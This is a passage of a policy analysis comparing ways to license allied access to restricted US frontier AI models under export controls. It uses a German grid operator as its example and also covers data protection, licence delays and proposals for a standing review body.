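A test based on place of work is easier to defend, since it treats everyone in the Kraków office alike. The engineers there could argue that it indirectly discriminates against them because most of them are Polish, but the company could answer that the supplier does not serve that office. The German engineer who moves to Kraków might argue that the rule discourages free movement, but a court would probably find the loss of one software tool too slight an obstacle.

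The practical burden would be greater than the legal risk. The Kraków team would have to send its code to Lyon and wait for colleagues there to run the search. The Kraków team could get the results back if the agreement allows findings to be shared with whoever has to fix a flaw. Lyon staff would also lose access during business trips to Poland.

A test based on headquarters would suit this company best, because all 60 engineers could use the model. But the French staff of a Warsaw company with an office in Lyon would have no access. If French officials helped run the test, Poland could complain that France was discriminating against Polish companies, which have the right under EU law to set up in France on equal terms.

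Checking nationality also raises a data-protection problem. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal ground to process its staff's nationality for a new purpose. A duty under US law does not qualify as a "legal obligation", one of the grounds the regulation accepts, and employees can rarely refuse their employer freely enough for consent to be valid. The company would have to show that its legitimate interest in the model outweighs the intrusion, which is hard if the check leads to unlawful discrimination. The works council in Leipzig would also have a say over any system that records what each engineer does.

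Even if the company reported only which users had passed, the developer would still have logs on American servers linking requests to named engineers. The company could replace each engineer's name with a code and keep the key linking codes to names in Lyon.

American rules already offer two ways to avoid the nationality problem. Under the EAR, a foreign organisation that may receive controlled technology can generally share it with permanent employees who are citizens only of listed allied countries, if they work in one of those countries or the United States. The list includes Poland and every other EU member except Cyprus and Malta. The State Department's arms-export rules let some foreign employers screen staff of any nationality for substantial contacts with embargoed countries. This is fairer to the Polish engineers but requires asking more intrusive questions.

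ENISA's role makes it even harder to treat member states differently. The agency serves all 27, and the EU's staff rules forbid reserving posts for citizens of particular countries. If ENISA used Mythos to find a flaw in Polish grid software, it could hardly withhold the finding from the Polish government. A scheme that already serves ENISA would do better to make organisations in every EU country eligible and then refuse individual sites that fail a security inspection. The Kraków office could then qualify on its own security, and the Lyon company would not have to check anyone's nationality.

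## Comparing the designs: replacing licensing or working beside it

Making organisations in every EU country eligible would spare the Lyon company a nationality check, but US officials would still have to choose the scheme's legal form. They could write the eligibility rule into the export regulations, apply it through an informal partner programme, or have no such rule and decide every case by licence.

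### Three designs

- Individual licences only: Commerce requires a licence for every foreign use of a restricted model, as Lutnick did in June, and BIS decides each application.
- A partner network with no licence requirement: developers and US officials agree on a list of partners, who then use the model remotely. Allies got Mythos in roughly this way before the June directive and again afterwards.
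- A standing exception: Commerce requires a licence, but a published rule exempts partners that meet its conditions. The version compared here uses the four membership criteria suggested for the Fukuoka hospitals and the sample withdrawal clause.

| | Individual licences | Network, no licence requirement | Standing exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | A named user has written permission for named items | Nobody needs permission until Commerce sends a letter | Anyone who meets the conditions has permission while the rule lasts |
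| Speed | 62 days on average in 2025, for each licence | No deadline | 30 days once, then no wait for later models |
| Leakage | US agencies check each user, with legal penalties for breaches | The developer checks users, with mostly contractual penalties | An auditor checks users, with legal penalties for breaches |
| Reversibility | BIS can revoke a licence without notice | The developer can end access within hours | Commerce has to give notice, except in an emergency |
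| Accountability | BIS gives the developer reasons, and the developer can appeal | Nobody owes the partner an explanation | The rule is public, and the partner's government sees the evidence for a suspension |

An individual licence gives a user more legal certainty than supporters of the other designs might expect. Under Lutnick's June letter, a German company that already held one could have kept using Mythos 5 that evening, if Anthropic could keep the company's account separate. But the licence would have covered only the model it named.

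None of the designs rules out leaks. In April a small group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems, according to OKDIARIO's *Anthropic kept Mythos away from the public because it was too dangerous* (2026). Anthropic was investigating and had found no sign that its own systems were affected. The same could have happened through a licensed user's contractor. The designs differ more in what the government can do after a leak than in how well they prevent one.

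A published exception can also reflect politics. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) improved the United Arab Emirates' export status in July, it credited the country's support for American security interests (BIS, 2026). In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed instead to Emirati investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. She could object within weeks because BIS had announced the change. The partner list is secret, so nobody outside the administration can raise a similar objection to a name on it.

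### How long a licence takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 38 days in fiscal 2023 and 60 in 2024. Warren blames the current leadership for the slowdown, and the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff under that leadership, but most of the slowdown came before President Trump returned to office. BIS also cites a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025.

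Those averages cover every kind of item, and a frontier model would probably get closer scrutiny than most, so the figures for chips may be a better guide. Licences for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

Some exporters report much longer waits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. More than half reported average waits of over 180 days. Among the seven that did not mainly export to China, the median was 135 days. Firms also described particularly long delays for deemed exports, which would affect developers with foreign engineers. The sample is small, two thirds of the firms are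 in the semiconductor industry, and firms with bad experiences were more likely to respond.

Exporters also doubt that BIS keeps to its own timetable. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), only 30 per cent of companies said that it does so to a great or moderate extent. A bill introduced in the current US Congress would require BIS to report its average and median processing times and the number of applications on hold.

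Licensing could be faster. ECRA encourages decisions within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Licensing*. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* reports that in early 2026 British officials closed 66 per cent of applications in their newer licensing system within 20 working days.

Applications need not overwhelm BIS if only restricted models require them. If 150 foreign organisations each applied for all three versions of Mythos 5 released between June and November, BIS would receive 450 applications, about 1.5 per cent of its 2025 total. But licensing every foreign user of a public model such as Fable 5 would be impossible.

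### A German grid operator applies

Suppose a German company that runs high-voltage power lines wants twelve engineers to use a restricted model remotely to search its control software for flaws. The comparison makes these assumptions:

1. In the two designs that involve licensing, Commerce has imposed a requirement like the one in June, and it validly covers remote use.
2. The operator has already vetted its engineers and passed a security audit.
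3. The developer wants the customer and has room for it.
4. Paperwork takes 5 days, and so does setting up accounts.
5. BIS and the other departments take 62 days in total, the 2025 average.
6. The standing exception is already in force, and Commerce uses all of the 30 days it has to object.
7. Without a licence requirement, the operator's wait falls within the range that ENISA experienced.

The assumption about vetting is optimistic. Germany's cabinet only approved plans in October to screen more staff at power grids and similar sites for extremism or vulnerability to blackmail, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to expand security vetting of critical infrastructure staff* (2026). Proving that the operator matters should be easier, because German cybersecurity law already has a category for operators of critical installations, as the solar industry association BSW-Solar (2026) explains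 in its guidance to energy companies.

| Design | Step | Who decides | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Prepare the application | Developer | 5 (assumed) |
| | Check it and refer it | BIS | Up to 9 |
| | Recommend approval or denial | Defense, Energy and State | Up to 30 |
| | Settle any disagreement | Interagency committees, then the President | Up to 51 |
| | Set up accounts | Developer | 5 (assumed) |
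| | Total | | 72 at the 2025 average, 100 at the legal limit |
| Network, no licence requirement | Vet the operator | Developer | No deadline |
| | Comment on the name | White House officials | No deadline |
| | Set up accounts | Developer | No deadline |
| | Total | | About 7 to 101, going by ENISA |
| Standing exception | Notify Commerce | Developer | 5 (assumed) |
| | Object, if there is evidence against the operator | Commerce | 30 (assumed) |
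| | Set up accounts | Developer | 5 (assumed) |
| | Total | | 40 |

The network's range is so wide because ENISA waited much longer for Anthropic's model than for OpenAI's. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By 1 June, Anthropic had agreed to let the agency into Project Glasswing, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Commission confirmed access to Mythos 5 on 10 September, 101 days later. A licence requirement was in force for only 18 of the 101 days.

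A private company might wait longer than an EU agency. In April, even Germany's national cybersecurity authority, the Federal Office for Information Security, had not been able to test Mythos, although it was in contact with Anthropic, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026).

For a first model, a licence may be quicker than the standing exception. If BIS decided in 20 working days (about 28 calendar days), the operator would have its licence and accounts after 38 days. The exception saves time on the next model, because membership covers successor models and the operator only needs new accounts.

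With individual licences, the operator would have to apply again for each new model. If it had applied for Mythos 5.1 on the day of its release, 1 September, it would have got access on 12 November, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. BIS could avoid this by licensing a class of models, but an individual licence would then closely resemble network membership.

The developer could ask BIS to process its application faster. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license processing focusing on national security, safety* (2026) describes priority treatment for exports urgently needed for US national security or to protect life and property, and an export to protect a power grid might qualify. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* says that emergency licences expire by the end of the month after approval, whereas ordinary ones usually last four years. An emergency licence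 would be long enough for one search of the operator's systems but not for continuous monitoring.

The operator might also get help without using the model or needing an account, if an American partner ran the search and sent back the results. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an Anthropic programme that brings in outside companies to protect power and water systems. Under another worldwide letter, however, the partner might have to check whether the results were themselves controlled technology.

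### If Commerce intervenes again

Suppose the operator has had access for six months when officials hear of another jailbreak and want the model offline that evening.

If the operator holds an individual licence, BIS can revoke it without notice. A new application would take another 72 days on the same assumptions, unless Commerce first lifted the requirement for everyone.

In the network with no licence requirement, the operator has no protection from a new letter. June gives a rough idea of how long it might wait for access. Lutnick exempted the first organisations after 14 days, but they were all American. He removed the requirement after 18 days, and ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was not confirmed until 72 days after that. A German operator could therefore be without the model for 18 to 90 days.

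With the standing exception, the operator keeps access for its registered uses for 24 hours after Commerce calls Berlin. The suspension lasts 14 days, or 28 if the Secretary renews it. That is longer than the June controls lasted, so the clause does not guarantee a shorter interruption, but the operator would know the latest date by which access should return, which nobody knew in June.

### Whether a network can replace licensing

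A licence for remote use identifies the user, sets conditions and gives the government a way to stop the service. A developer can do this faster for partners it knows, because it sees their requests and can suspend an account within hours. Export licensing developed for goods that leave the seller's control, whereas a model on the developer's own servers stays under the developer's control. This is the best argument for letting a network replace individual licences.

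It does not apply to weights, which leave the developer's control. Before a British agency gets a copy, the United States needs to check the agency and be able to enforce the conditions.

The argument also assumes that developers will turn away users whom officials distrust, even if no law requires it. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that his bureau could restrict the spread of the models and that companies were now aware of this, S&P Global reported. He was describing what could happen to companies that didn't follow the process in Trump's executive order. By his account, the voluntary arrangement already works beside the export power and depends partly on it. Without that power, a developer could admit a profitable customer over officials' objections.

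Using an informal list beside licensing leaves allies uncertain, because a letter can override any such list. A standing exception would reduce the uncertainty, but no licence requirement for these models is in force today, so BIS would have to create one before it could exempt anyone. A German operator that can now use a model without permission would have to qualify for permission, and BIS would be claiming that remote use is an export.

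BIS could avoid that drawback by writing a standby exception. The exception would have no effect while models needed no licence, but would automatically exempt listed partners from any future letter unless Commerce met the emergency conditions in the withdrawal clause. BIS would have to amend its provision on military-intelligence users, which allows almost no exceptions. It could also state in the rule that it is not deciding whether remote use is an export. A later administration could repeal the rule, but would have to do so publicly.

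Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) makes a broader case for such a framework. It predicts that Washington will give different countries different versions of the same models, and urges it to agree on terms before improvised decisions create a lasting hierarchy. Allies with the best access would commit to common security standards, incident reporting and limits on sharing the technology. In return, the United States would withdraw access only in an emergency. A standby exception could contain these terms for remote users. Model weights would still need a licence requirement, with an exception for approved sites.

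### What legal penalties add

Defenders of licensing can point to the enforcement record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for sending chip-making equipment to a company on a US trade blacklist. A company that breaks export law risks penalties of this size and prison for its executives, while a partner that breaks a developer's terms may lose its account and face a claim for damages.

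This matters most when the developer's interests differ from the government's. Suppose a developer in an informal network learns that a large customer has given its login to a Chinese affiliate. The developer might quietly warn the customer to avoid losing the contract. If reporting the breach were a condition of a licence exception, staying silent could cost the developer far more than the contract was worth.

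The strongest reply is that penalties come too late. Applied Materials paid a penalty after its equipment had already gone to the blacklisted company. Of the 1,840 checks BIS made on foreign recipients in fiscal 2025, 1,786 took place after shipment. By contrast, a developer that reads its logs can spot unusual use of a model and stop it the same day.

Under a standing exception, however, the developer monitors the accounts, and a partner or developer that breaks the conditions faces penalties under export law. The case for penalties is therefore a good reason to prefer an exception to a purely voluntary network, but not a good reason to make each ally apply for its own licence.

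### Unpredictable controls and Chinese models

Critics of the June directive argue that sudden restrictions drive customers to Chinese models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says these models are cheaper and close behind American ones, so every unpredictable pause pushes companies and governments towards them. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that five Democratic senators gave the administration a similar warning in August. The risk consultancy RANE also thinks the limits on releases could help Chinese developers win foreign markets.

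Chinese models were already popular. RUSI noted in its June commentary that Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded model family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that Singapore had built its national programme on it. But that popularity has other causes, including price and the freedom to download the models. None of these sources measured how many customers switched because of the June shutdown.

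Evidence from other exports suggests the effect is real where buyers have an alternative. In the CSIS survey, 54 per cent of firms said licensing delays had cost them business, and 88 per cent said foreign competitors made comparable products. A Canadian lawyer who uses a public model to draft contracts has many substitutes, but the German grid operator has fewer because the best closed models are still ahead at the hardest cyber tasks.

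Chicago Policy Review replies that Europe would only exchange dependence on the United States for deeper dependence on China. That argument is convincing for a service running on Chinese servers, but less so for an open model that the operator downloads and runs itself, because neither government can switch off that copy.

Reuters reported that Lutnick feared Chinese or Russian military intelligence could use the June models. He could reasonably accept some lost sales to prevent that. But the critics object to unpredictability. A strict rule that bars unverified users but sets out how the grid operator can qualify would protect against diversion and give the operator less reason to look elsewhere.

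### A shut-off power without standards

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) accepts that Commerce had a plausible legal basis for the June directive. He objects that Lutnick acted through a letter without standards, on disputed facts, and during a wider conflict between the administration and Anthropic. He argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process.

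The government's best defence is that nobody can list in advance every way a model might become dangerous. Congress could take years to agree on a standard, and a detailed one might show attackers what officials can't detect.

Those reasons justify a broad standard and keeping some evidence secret, but they don't justify having no standard. Congress could, for example, allow a suspension only if a jailbreak gave attackers something they couldn't get from models already on sale. A government tester could have checked that within days in June, starting with Anthropic's finding that weaker models could reproduce the exploit.

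### A standing review body

Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency for the task, built on CAISI. It would review new models for 30 days before release and publish written findings. If a credible threat emerged later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the specific claim before it could issue a temporary order, and 30 days to produce a full written decision. The order would lapse if the agency missed the deadline, and developers could go to court.

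The agency could also choose remedies short of a shutdown. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a more serious one could lead to tighter limits on access and more complete logs. If officials had started this timetable on the afternoon of 12 June, Fable 5 would have stayed available until at least Monday 15 June, unless Anthropic withdrew it voluntarily. But a temporary order, in force while the agency finished its decision, could then have lasted longer than the 18 days of the actual controls.

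Anthropic also called for regulation to set out a durable, transparent process that applies equally to all developers. The company has an obvious interest in its competitors facing the same rules.

Critics expect large companies or the White House to capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the present system is easier to capture, because one chief executive's report to the government set off a worldwide shutdown with no independent check. He proposes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, public findings, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. Those protections would help, but Congress would have to pay for them. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million.

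Another objection is that a mandatory 30-day review is itself a form of licensing. Rasser considers a known delay less harmful than an unpredictable shutdown, and much of the review could run alongside tests developers already do. For allies, though, the agency would solve only part of the problem. Rasser suggests that governments first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only much later align their export controls. An evaluation can show that a model is safe enough to release, but the German operator would still need a rule that lets it use the restricted version.

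### A checklist for formal access

An ally can judge a proposed scheme by whether the grid operator could find out before applying what it has to do and what happens if officials refuse. The table applies six tests to allied companies and agencies that want to use restricted US models. It covers only what is public as of early December 2026.

| Test | What would meet it | Position in December 2026 |
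|---|---|---|
| Published instrument | A public rule, statute or agreement that covers foreign partners | Not met. The executive order is public, but the framework is not, and neither is known to guarantee foreign access |
| Criteria | Conditions an applicant can check for itself | Not met. No published rule explains how officials choose partners |
| Deadline | A date by which officials must decide on an applicant | Not met. The order's 30 days limit the government's early access to a model, not decisions about partners |
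| Reasons | A written explanation for a refusal | Not met. No published rule requires one |
| Appeal | Review by someone other than the official who refused | Not met. The senators asked in August what appeal developers would have, and no procedure for partners is public |
| Withdrawal rule | Stated grounds, notice and an end date | Not met. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose controls without publishing any of these |

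Individual licensing would meet more of these tests than the present arrangement, but it would fail the last one because BIS can revoke a licence without notice.

The White House could make progress on the first two tests without waiting for Congress. It completed the framework in August and could publish everything except the classified threshold. It could also add a paragraph on whether foreign organisations can become partners and, if so, how they qualify.
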